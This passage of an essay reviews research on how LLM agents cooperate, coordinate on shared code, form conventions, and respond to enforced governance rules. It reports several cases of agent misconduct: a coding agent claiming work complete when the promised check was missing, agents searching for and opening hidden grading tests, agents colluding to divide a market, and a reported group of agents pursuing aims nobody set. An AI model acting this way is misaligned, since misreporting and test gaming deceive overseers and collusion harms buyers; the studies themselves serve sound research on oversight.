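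The models also date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest test is in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026). Five copies of a model had to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test only eight inputs per function, so pooling the results would help them all. The prompt mentioned a message board but no other agents, and each agent was instructed to maximise its own score.

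Stronger models tended to post more messages to the board. Among OpenAI's models, the average per run rose from none for GPT-6 Luna to about 7 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 35 for GPT-6 Astra. Only three of the 13 models gained much from the board. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained the most. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average earns 0.5. In one run, Argon's agents asked one another to hold their tests until they had a joint plan, while Astra's agents shared results only after using most of their tests.

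Capability alone did not explain why agents withheld help, since Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Fable 5.1 posted about five messages per run, but these were mostly final reports that came too late to help.

Eichhorn and colleagues also tried a version without a message board, in which a fictitious agent asked for data through a file. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 saw the request and none replied. Some Fable agents judged the request irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. That may be good judgement, since the furniture maker would not want its agent to send data to every stranger who asks, even if sending it takes no effort.

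*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) likewise found, across eleven models, that the more capable a model was, the less of its solo success it lost when it had to coordinate. The weakest models lost about half, and even the best lost some.

In both of these studies, agents gain from working together. The results are less encouraging when helping means giving something up. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on one-off games such as a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up one point to give the other player two. All the models defected throughout, regardless of size or whether they reasoned before answering. Earlier work had suggested that reasoning reduces cooperation. In games where players pay into a common fund, *Corrupted by Reasoning* found contribution rates of about 90% for models like Llama-3.3-70B and about 40% for OpenAI's o1 and o3 series.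 Li and Shirado (2025) found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less.

How much a model cooperates may depend more on its developer than on its general ability. In another contribution game, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured cooperation rates of 100% for Claude, 96% for Gemini, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) had four newer models write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and simulated which strategies would spread. The developer predicted the outcome better than the model's generation did. But the models wrote aggressive and cooperative strategies on request, so this is evidence of how well they write each kind, not of which they would choose.

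If these differences come from training, developers could make their models more helpful without building any institution. That would not be enough between companies, because a principal who wants a hard bargainer can pick a different model.

Most of these groups were also made up of identical copies, which may cooperate unusually well or badly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching between 60% and 80%. The agents that withheld information from one another in the office experiment were also copies, but their instructions did not mention this.

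Real markets will mix models from different developers. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put up to five model families in one group and showed the agents one another's family names. The agents split into factions and cooperated less, even when the researchers shuffled the names, making them false. Without the names, the factions disappeared. This matters for attribution, which a coordination layer can provide without telling the other agents which model they are dealing with.

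## Coding agents working on the same codebase

Suppose a program lists customers with the line `sorted(names)`. One developer asks an agent to make the sorting ignore capitalization, so that "adams" comes before "Baker". Another developer asks a different agent to let users choose descending order. The first agent changes the line to `sorted(names, key=str.lower)`. The second, working on its own copy, changes it to `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. Each change works on its own, but Git, the program most developers use to combine their edits, can't merge two different replacements for the same line, so it reports a conflict. Keeping either version loses the other feature. Either agent could easily have written a line that does both, `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`, if it had known about both requests.

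These agents have different principals with compatible aims, and neither has a reason to withhold help, but such pairs often fail. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the first benchmark for them. The researchers wrote families of features for 12 open-source code libraries and checked that all the features in a family could work together. Every pair of features within a family is a task, for a total of 652. Each agent gets one feature to add, cannot see the other's, and edits a separate copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears at the recipient's next step. At the end, software merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features.

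Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half of what one agent completed when it did both jobs. Splitting the work does not have to lower the completion rate this much. In the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three.

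On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Some of that drop would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that could fail. But if features failed independently, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so extra features alone do not explain the decline.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced the number of merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the number of completed tasks. Agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 50 failed runs and sorted them into three types:

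- **Expectation (42%).** An agent had heard the other's plan but wrote its own code as if the other's would not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the work complete, but the merged code did not contain the check.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents never exchanged what they needed to know. One asked which of two approaches the other preferred and got no reply.

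Commitment failures are hard to catch because neither agent can see the other's copy of the code. If one agent promises to edit lines 100 to 104, its partner can't tell whether it did.

Newer models score higher, but it isn't clear that splitting the work between agents has stopped hurting performance. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent solved 26 and an ordinary pair solved 13, the same halving as before. A pair using Relic, a system in which agents adopt working rules that software enforces, solved 28. That is a large improvement over the ordinary pair, but the two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance.

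Du and colleagues also found that 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks were broken. On the other 469, the best earlier system without a lead agent solved 59%, and Relic solved 79%. The original 25% is not directly comparable because it counts the broken tasks. If no agent could pass those tasks, excluding them would raise the 25% to about 35%, and the single agent's score would rise in the same proportion.

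How people divide the work matters too. In *TeamBench* (2026), agents split each job by role instead of by feature, and Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well in a team (37.8%) as alone (35.6%).

### Requests that nobody planned together

Agents in CooperBench are told that they have a teammate, but developers at a large company may not know that somebody else has just started an agent working on the same file. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark for this situation. Each of its 155 instances pairs an existing software task with a second request that another developer might plausibly make.

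In the 70 complementary pairs, the two changes have to fit together. For example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other agent's code expects a dictionary. Git merges the changes and reports no conflict, but the program fails. In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code, as in the sorting example. "Contradictory" is slightly misleading, because the researchers kept only pairs for which some solution satisfies both requests. They also discarded contradictory pairs if a mechanical merge of two correct solutions worked. The results therefore measure how well agents handle clashes, but not how often clashes happen.

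Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 instances, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. One agent that received both requests solved 62% of the contradictory pairs and 86% of the complementary ones. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, solved 16% and 57%. Three smaller models from other developers, each running in two coding programs, attempted all 155 instances. Their average success rate on contradictory pairs fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two, and on complementary pairs it fell from 72% to 53%.

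The researchers then tried several ways to recover the loss. The table gives the results for Opus 4.8. Cost is the amount of text that all the agents read and wrote, weighted by price and scaled so that one agent doing both jobs costs 1.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
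| Told that another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Free messages through a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Messages at set points, shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Messages at set points, separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, and each told the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One turn each | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
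| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |

Telling the agents about each other barely helped. An agent could know that another was in the repository and still not know what it was trying to build. The ten-point gain on contradictory pairs was five pairs out of 50, which could be chance, and the smaller models averaged 19% with or without the warning.

Messages helped a little more but also cost more. For Opus 4.8 on contradictory pairs, only the most expensive version was distinguishable from no communication, and its extra successes barely outweighed its extra cost. Unaware agents cost about 7.3 times as much as a single-agent run for each contradictory pair they solved, compared with 7.0 times for agents with set message points and separate inboxes.

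When the agents took turns, the figure was 2.2. The second agent started from the first one's finished code, so it could see what it had to preserve. Taking turns recovered most of the loss for hardly any extra cost, and a second round raised the cost without clearly improving the work. The orchestrator did about as well with Opus 4.8, but the smaller models averaged only 46% with it on contradictory pairs. An orchestrator also has to receive both requests first, and separate principals may have no common place to send them.

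Turn-taking seems more workable at scale than Mediratta and colleagues argue. They say that with a hundred agents, each would have to wait for 99 others, but only agents changing the same code need to wait. Ordinary practice already comes close to this, because whoever merges second has to fix the conflict. In the experiment, neither agent could fix a failed merge. It tried three automatic ways of merging and counted a pair as solved if any of them produced working code, but the most sophisticated relied on a model with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A fairer test of existing practice would give Opus 4.8 the failed merge along with both requests.

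### Why agreeing was not enough

Weak programming does not explain the gap. In one version of the experiment, each Opus agent could run the tests for its own request while it worked. Each agent's code passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the combined code passed only 38% of the time. A single agent with the tests for both requests reached 98%.

Much of the trouble with messages was timing. Agents usually sent a message before they started editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the beginning and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only about a fifth before their first edit. Messages did not raise success in CooperBench either, at least with older models, even though it had the easy fix of delivering them automatically.

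Agents that did read their messages could still fail. In 59% of the contradictory conversations, they reached a concrete agreement about names, formats or who would edit what. Git still reported a conflict in 61% of the runs with such an agreement. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function but used different variable names or quotation marks, so their edits conflicted.

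When the agents knew each other's requests, they assigned an owner for the disputed code in 85% of their conversations about contradictory requests. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. The agents chose whether to assign an owner, so part of this difference may come from easier tasks.

Giving agents more information sometimes led them to undo more of each other's work. In the turn-taking runs, the second agent deleted at least half of the lines the first had just added in 30% of handovers when agents could see the history of earlier edits, compared with 15% when they could see only the current code. The transcripts suggest that agents mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. Attribution might work better if the history recorded which request each edit served.

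### The rounding rule that fell between two agents

Ownership also explains the clearest failure in *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026), a University College London study that ran teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents 1,902 times on small programming tasks. One task was to produce invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten times, always at the boundary between steps seven and eight.

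The agents had to work out when to round. Suppose three items each carry tax of 1.004. If the program rounds each amount to two decimal places, the total is 3.00, but if it rounds only the total, the result is 3.01. The agent responsible for step seven had instructions to pass the tax on unrounded, and the agent responsible for step eight had instructions to round everything once at the end. Together, these instructions specified when to round. All ten teams discussed rounding, but none resolved the question. In the smaller teams, one agent was responsible for both steps and could combine the instructions itself.

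Giving each agent a single step did not always make teams fail. In a longer task with 16 steps, teams of 16 agents passed all 30 runs. The risk seems to arise when a decision affects two agents' work and nobody is assigned to make it.

Naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably help. In repeat runs where two agents held conflicting rules, teams of eight succeeded about three quarters of the time with or without a coordinator. But only one sentence in the coordinator's own prompt gave it that role, and the other agents' prompts did not mention it. It also could not reject a result or assign work, whereas the orchestrator in ParallACT controlled who did what. The runs are therefore little evidence about how a coordinator with real authority would perform.

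Shared files had a larger effect, but they only reduced the amount of text agents produced, and only on one kind of task. When each agent held part of a specification, the agents tended to message one another individually. Requiring them to coordinate through shared files cut the text that teams of eight produced by about 42%, because an agent could write something once for everyone to read. On a task where each agent passed its output to the next, agents already relied on files, and the same requirement increased the text by 10%.

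The agents also searched for the hidden tests used to grade them, and opened them in 234 of the main runs. The researchers therefore moved the tests out of the agents' reach and repeated the main coordinator and file comparisons on the divided specification. Both results held, but the researchers did not repeat the invoice task.

### Claiming a task and recording that it is finished

Agents can also waste effort by doing the same task twice. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) describes grite, a system that keeps a shared task list inside the Git repository, without a central server.

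Grite builds the list from an event log that agents can add to but not delete from. Whenever an agent creates a task, comments on it or closes it, grite adds an event recording what happened, which agent did it and when. It computes each event's identifier from the event's contents, so an event altered later would no longer match its identifier. Agents can also sign their events.

Each agent has its own copy of the log, and the copies exchange events through Git. Grite works out the current state of the tasks by sorting the events by time, with fixed rules for ties, and replaying them. If two agents have changed a task's title, grite keeps the later change, and if they have added different labels, it keeps both. Two agents that have received the same events therefore see the same list, whatever order the events arrived in.

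A lease is a temporary claim on a task. An agent takes a lease before it starts, renews it while it works and releases it at the end. Another agent that asks for the same task while the lease is held is refused and looks for a different one. If the first agent crashes, its lease runs out and the task becomes available again.

Sarkar tested this with 32 agents choosing from a common pool of tasks. Without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated a finished task. Leases alone reduced this only to 64%, because once an agent finished a task and released it, another could lease and repeat it. When agents also checked the shared record of finished tasks, repetition fell to zero and the group completed more than three times as many different tasks per round as it did without coordination.

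However, these agents were simple scripts, and the tasks were abstract units with no real code. A script that always skips finished tasks will not repeat one it knows about, so the count of zero is mostly due to the design and is weak evidence of how language models would behave. Leases are also advisory, so an agent can ignore one, much as the agents in the simulated Nepalese town kept sending invitations that the platform refused.

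Leases on tasks would not have protected the sorting function either, because the two developers had asked for different things. The claim would have to cover the code itself. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes enforceable claims on code, but in July its test on 30 CooperBench pairs was still being planned.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related approach in *AECP*, with models including Claude Opus 4.8. A lead agent gives every module (a file or group of files) one owner. The owner records what the module will offer the rest of the program, such as the names of its functions and what they take and return. Software then rejects code that visibly departs from the record. If the owner changes the record, agents that depend on it cannot finish until they have read the new version. This approach raised the average test pass rate by 28.2% and shortened the work by 16.5%, compared with teams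 that exchanged free-form messages.

This would probably not have caught the rounding mistake. The software checks the code's structure without running it, and a rounded price usually has the same structure as an unrounded one. A test that ran both steps together would have exposed the mistake, provided someone had the job of writing it.

### An institution or ordinary engineering

Software teams have long assigned owners to files, claimed tasks in an issue tracker and run tests before merging. Most of the remedies in these experiments are those same practices adapted for agents, so they give little reason to think that agents need a new kind of institution.

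Tools and institutions are hard to separate, though. A repository that accepts changes to a module only from its owner already has a rule, a role and a consequence. Enforcing rules seems to matter. In one of the Relic experiments, Du and colleagues gave some new agents a set of rules that earlier agents had developed. Agents without the rules passed 25.4% of the tests, those that received them as text passed 34.6%, and those whose software also enforced them passed 41.2%. The advantage of enforcement over text alone is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points), but enforcement also did better in a separate comparison with Claude Opus 4.6.

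A company can already install such rules in its own repository, and an open-source project can impose them on every contributor. The evidence from coding agents is good evidence that capable agents often fail without some structure outside the model, but weak evidence that they need anything new between companies, because a repository already has a place to put the rules and somebody entitled to set them.

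None of the ParallACT or CooperBench tasks covers the harder case, in which no solution satisfies both principals. If one developer wants the customer list sorted from A to Z by default and another wants Z to A, no merge tool can satisfy both, so somebody needs the authority to choose. In most projects that is a maintainer, but if two firms jointly own the code their agents edit, they may first have to agree on who decides.

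The newest models could change some of these results. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 hold the top three places for senior-level programming tasks in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, but nobody appears to have run them on ParallACT. They may well read their messages earlier or repair a bad merge more reliably. But even a more capable agent can only guess that someone will want the list in descending order if it is never told about the second request.

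## Agents that organised themselves, and whether stronger models will suffice

The coding agents mostly did better under rules that somebody else had set. In other experiments, groups of agents have settled on shared rules by themselves. These experiments are the best evidence against the claim that coordination requires deliberate design.

### A convention that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had a group of 24 language-model agents repeatedly play a letter-matching game in pairs. In each round, a program picked two agents at random, and each named one of ten letters without conferring. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, whichever letter they had chosen. If not, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five games. The prompt described a game between two players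 and did not mention a group, so no agent had instructions to find a letter that everybody would use.

Two agents choosing letters at random match one time in ten, so they lose 35 points per game on average. Yet within about 15 rounds, every agent in groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was using the same letter as the rest of its group. Groups running the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly as smaller ones.

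Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and dropped one that had not. As a letter becomes more common, the agents using it match more often and keep it, which makes it even more common.

Groups also had preferences that their members lacked. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose each about half the time, but groups tended to settle on M. A bias toward M appeared by the third game. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q next only 45% of the time. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed which convention a group would adopt.

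Barrie and Törnberg doubt that the agents discovered anything in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025). They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is best. The agents may therefore have been reproducing what they had read about such games. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models believe they have a single opponent. If each pair stuck to its first match, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

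Where agents learned to settle on a convention hardly matters to whether they need institutions, because an agent that learned it from textbooks can still do it. But knowing about a practice is not always enough for agents to adopt it. The trading agents, for example, never turned IOUs into money. The letter game made it easier to settle on a convention by giving agents a short list of options and points for every match.

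Even then, the agents may not agree. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulated the two-word game using choice probabilities taken from four models, and for some pairs of words the groups did not converge in runs of up to 100,000 rounds.

Conventions can also be easy to overturn. Once a group had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always gave the other one. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2%, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. A company might therefore run enough agents to change a market's convention in its favour, for example on who pays for returned goods. Nobody knows whether the other agents would follow if the new convention cost them money, because both letters earned the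 same reward in the experiment.

### Choosing their own roles

Agents can also divide up work without a manager. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) gave groups of 16 agents complex jobs, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned the roles and the other agents worked simultaneously. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read what earlier agents had finished, then chose a role or sat out. When the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judging model scored the groups with a coordinator 0.77 out of 1 and the groups that chose their own roles 0.88.

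The difference may come from access to finished work, which the agents working in order could read and the coordinated agents could not, rather than from freedom to choose roles. Coding agents also did much better when they took turns. In a test with a smaller model, agents that chose roles all at once scored 0.50 because several often picked the same role, while agents working in order scored 0.72. So the agents organised themselves well, but within a sequence that Dochkina had designed. They also had a common task, and no agent stood to gain from another's failure.

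### Cooperation learned from other players

Cooperation can emerge even when each agent learns only from its own score. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a prisoner's dilemma in 100-round matches, each against a single opponent. Each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, such as usually forgiving a betrayal. The network received no information about which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt. Networks trained this way ended up cooperating with one another.

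The researchers traced how this happened by training the steps separately:

1. Varied opponents teach a network to find the best reply to whatever strategy it meets.
2. This makes it open to extortion. An opponent can cooperate just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the network, while betraying it often enough to take the larger share.
3. When two extorting networks meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforces the change.

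Networks that trained only against other learners ended up betraying one another. So did networks that received information identifying their opponent, because they no longer had to work out who they were playing. This is weak evidence against attribution in markets, because the information included the exact strategy of each simple program, and a verified company name reveals far less.

These were small networks rather than language models, but *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language-model agents also tend to cooperate over several rounds when both sides can gain. Repetition matters because a player that betrays its partner in one round can suffer for it in the next, but the restaurant chain may buy 200 chairs only once. When Tewolde and colleagues had language models play repeated games with changing partners, cooperation fell drastically. Learning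 to adapt is therefore more promising for long-standing business partners than for strangers.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and begun inventing a private language. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading new posts and perhaps writing something.

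Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this came from people prompting their agents. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. The result is 0 if every gap is four hours, and above 1 if the gaps are one, one and ten hours. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of six viral phenomena, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

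The percentages are less reliable than they look. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active agents it examined had irregular timing, but often because they acted in bursts, with less than a second between actions. No person types that fast, so these agents were probably running scripts. Li excluded comments, which *Form Without Function* included, but a script can post irregularly too. Li's other evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular agents returned first, which shows that their owners were paying attention but not that the owners wrote the posts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is probably right that public records alone cannot settle the question.

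There was little conversation, whoever was behind the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, nobody replied to any comment, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own thread. Only 3.3% of interactions between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Li cites an earlier analysis that found about a third of messages duplicated popular templates.

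Researchers disagree about whether lasting norms formed. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely changed in response to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, and that no agent stayed influential for long. Both may be right, because an agent that has just read a community's posts can match their style without carrying anything over to its next visit.

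Popular words survived on Moltbook, but their uses kept shifting. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, found that the word "crustafarian" spread to more than 80 communities. They also measured how much the words surrounding each term changed from week to week, and found about twice as much change on Moltbook as on Reddit. They attribute this to the agents' underlying models, which do not learn from the conversations. Turnover may also have contributed, since 92.7% of the agents with at least five actions had become inactive before Zerhoudi and colleagues finished collecting data.

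Moltbook's agents were much better at following rules than at making them. When the forum limited what newcomers could do, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. But Moltbook is weak evidence that agents cannot form norms, because most had no shared task and lost nothing by ignoring one another, whereas agents in the letter game lost points for every mismatch.

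Agents with more to do may influence one another more. In *Emergence World* (2026), agents running Grok broke the rules of a simulated world in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, and in 0.4% when they lived with agents running other models. Claude agents broke no rules among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed world. The mixed world had so few agents that chance could explain some of these differences. If the effect is real, the agents around an agent can influence its behaviour somewhat as a formal rule would, for better or worse.

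### The case for relying on stronger models

These results suggest a serious argument that no one needs to build a coordination layer. Agents already form conventions without being asked. Where none exists, a capable agent can write, test and publish a message format that other agents can start using within minutes. Such an agent can also build the tools a market needs, though the barter game did not allow this.

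Stronger models can also make some rules redundant, as Han found. A layer designed around the weaknesses of today's agents could be obsolete before companies agree to adopt it. To make promises more reliable, agents can draft contracts, ask for deposits and refuse to deal with cheats.

This is convincing where agents want the same outcome. In the letter game, an agent that abandons the group's letter loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so the convention needs no enforcement. A promise to deliver chairs is different because the furniture maker may gain by breaking it. Suppose the restaurant chain has agreed to pay $40,000, and in February another buyer offers $50,000. Breaking the promise would gain the maker $10,000. If the contract sets a penalty of $15,000 but the chain has only an even chance of collecting it, the expected penalty is $7,500, so the maker still expects to gain $2,500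 by breaking the promise.

In general, suppose a party gains *g* by breaking a promise and has a chance *p* of having to pay a penalty *L*, which includes any lost future business. Self-interest favours keeping the promise only when *p* × *L* is at least *g*. A stronger model could help the chain write a larger penalty into the contract or notice a breach sooner. But it could not make the maker pay, and the maker's agent would also be getting better at finding loopholes.

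The chain's agent could demand that the maker leave a deposit with a third party. That would probably work, but it relies on an outside institution, such as a bank, with a court behind it. Refusing to deal with cheats requires a record that other agents maintain and consult. Moltbook had a reputation score, but it had almost no relation to how active an agent was, and the highest-scoring agent had made only four posts. A better model could design a better score, but it would still have to persuade rivals to use it.

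Agents may also coordinate well on something their principals or the public would not want. The furniture makers' agents could adopt a convention of never undercutting one another, and every restaurant would pay more for its chairs. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI were meant to work separately but communicated, divided labour and formed conventions in pursuit of aims nobody had set them. Törnberg therefore distinguishes what a group of agents can accomplish from whether the group serves purposes people have set, and argues that institutions must address both. More capable models let a group accomplish more, but do not necessarily make it serve those purposes better. Better-behaved models might refuse to collude, but principals who benefit from collusion can choose other models.

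Coordination does not always require deliberate design, since groups of agents agreed on a letter that no designer had picked. Design could still be necessary when agents act for principals whose interests conflict, because none of these experiments tested whether agents could enforce a promise that one such principal would gain by breaking. The results also don't rule out the weaker claim that capable agents often fail without suitable institutions, since agents that can form a convention when every match earns points may still fail when they can gain by cheating.

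Whether agents need a new layer, rather than the banks and courts that already exist, remains open. None of these experiments compared the two.

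## Experiments that change the rules and keep the agents

If one group of agents cooperates and another doesn't, the cause may be their models or their rules. A more direct way to test whether the rules themselves matter is to give the same models the same job under different rules and see if their behavior changes. In the barter game, for example, the same agents failed at barter but succeeded when they had money and an exchange.

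*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) kept the incentives and swapped the models, and cooperation changed markedly. Experiments that change the rules and keep the agents therefore don't show that models are unimportant. They also don't fully isolate the effect of the rules, because agents learn about rules from their prompts, so changing the rules usually changes what the agents read as well.

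### From a warning to a suspension

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose writing the rules for agents as a governance graph. The graph lists the standings an agent can have, such as active or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. Each move has a trigger, and each penalised standing has a sanction and at least one route back to good standing. The graph is set out in a public, machine-readable document called the manifest. A program called the Oracle compares the agents' visible actions with the manifest, and another called the Controller moves agents between standings and applies the sanctions. Neither program needs any information about the agents' underlying models.

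Suppose two furniture makers' agents stop competing, so that one sells only chairs and the other only tables. Under the graph that the same research group later tested, a violation proceeds like this:

1. Both makers start as Active. The Oracle detects that each product has had a single dominant seller for some time, and opens a case.
2. The Controller checks that the graph permits a move to Warning, makes the move and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite. The warning costs nothing, but both agents read about it in their next prompt.
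3. If the division continues, a maker moves to Fined. It loses 35% of its profit for the round, or $200 if that is more, so a maker that earned $1,800 pays $630. Further violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%.
4. If even that fails for long enough, the maker moves to Suspended and must produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
5. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined maker that behaves well for two rounds earns a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one level or return to Active. It gets no relief while the market is still too concentrated.

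A simpler graph could have only two standings, Active and Suspended. The designer would then have about three settings to choose, instead of at least eighteen for the four standings above, but a small slip would carry the same penalty as forming a cartel.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that graphs make large groups easier to govern. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together even if each agent behaves well alone. A designer has to check the graph only once, however many agents it covers. But one check is enough only if the triggers catch every harmful pattern and the penalties always exceed the gains. A larger group can find patterns that two agents can't, such as taking turns to win contracts.

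### Two firms that divided a market

In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms would earn more if they all limited production, but each can gain by producing more while the others limit theirs.

Suppose the price of chairs is $100 minus half the number of chairs produced, and the same goes for tables. One maker can produce a chair for $40 and a table for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. If each chooses the most profitable quantities given what the other makes, each produces about 47 of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are about $63, and each earns about $1,440 a round. If each makes 60 of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each earns $1,800. Either could earn another $200 that round by also making 20 of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if each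 expects that doing so would reduce its later profits.

In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents play this kind of game. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents couldn't send messages, but they saw recent prices, quantities and profits and kept notes from round to round.

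The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the agents had no rules against collusion. In another, the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms. In the third, the governance graph was in force. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition.

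| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at level 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The collusion level depends on how much more each firm specialises, and how much more one firm dominates each product, than under ordinary competition. Dominance is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms share a product equally and 1 if one firm has it all. In the furniture example, the sum is 0.54 under competition and 1 under complete division. That is 86% higher, which is enough for level 4.

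Enforcement lowered average collusion by 1.28 levels compared with no rules and by 1.20 compared with the written ban. Relative to the usual variation between runs, the effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) are 1.28 and 1.21. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Collusion fell in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect overall. It seemed to help with pairs of Grok agents, whose average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the average for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

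The fines could cancel the gain from dividing the market. In the furniture example, each maker earns about $356 more per round by dividing the market than by competing. The lowest fine is $630, so it cancels that gain if the maker pays it in at least 57% of rounds. A fine of 100% does so if the maker pays it in at least 20% of rounds. The calculation is the same as for the maker's broken promise.

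The threat alone was rarely enough, though. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

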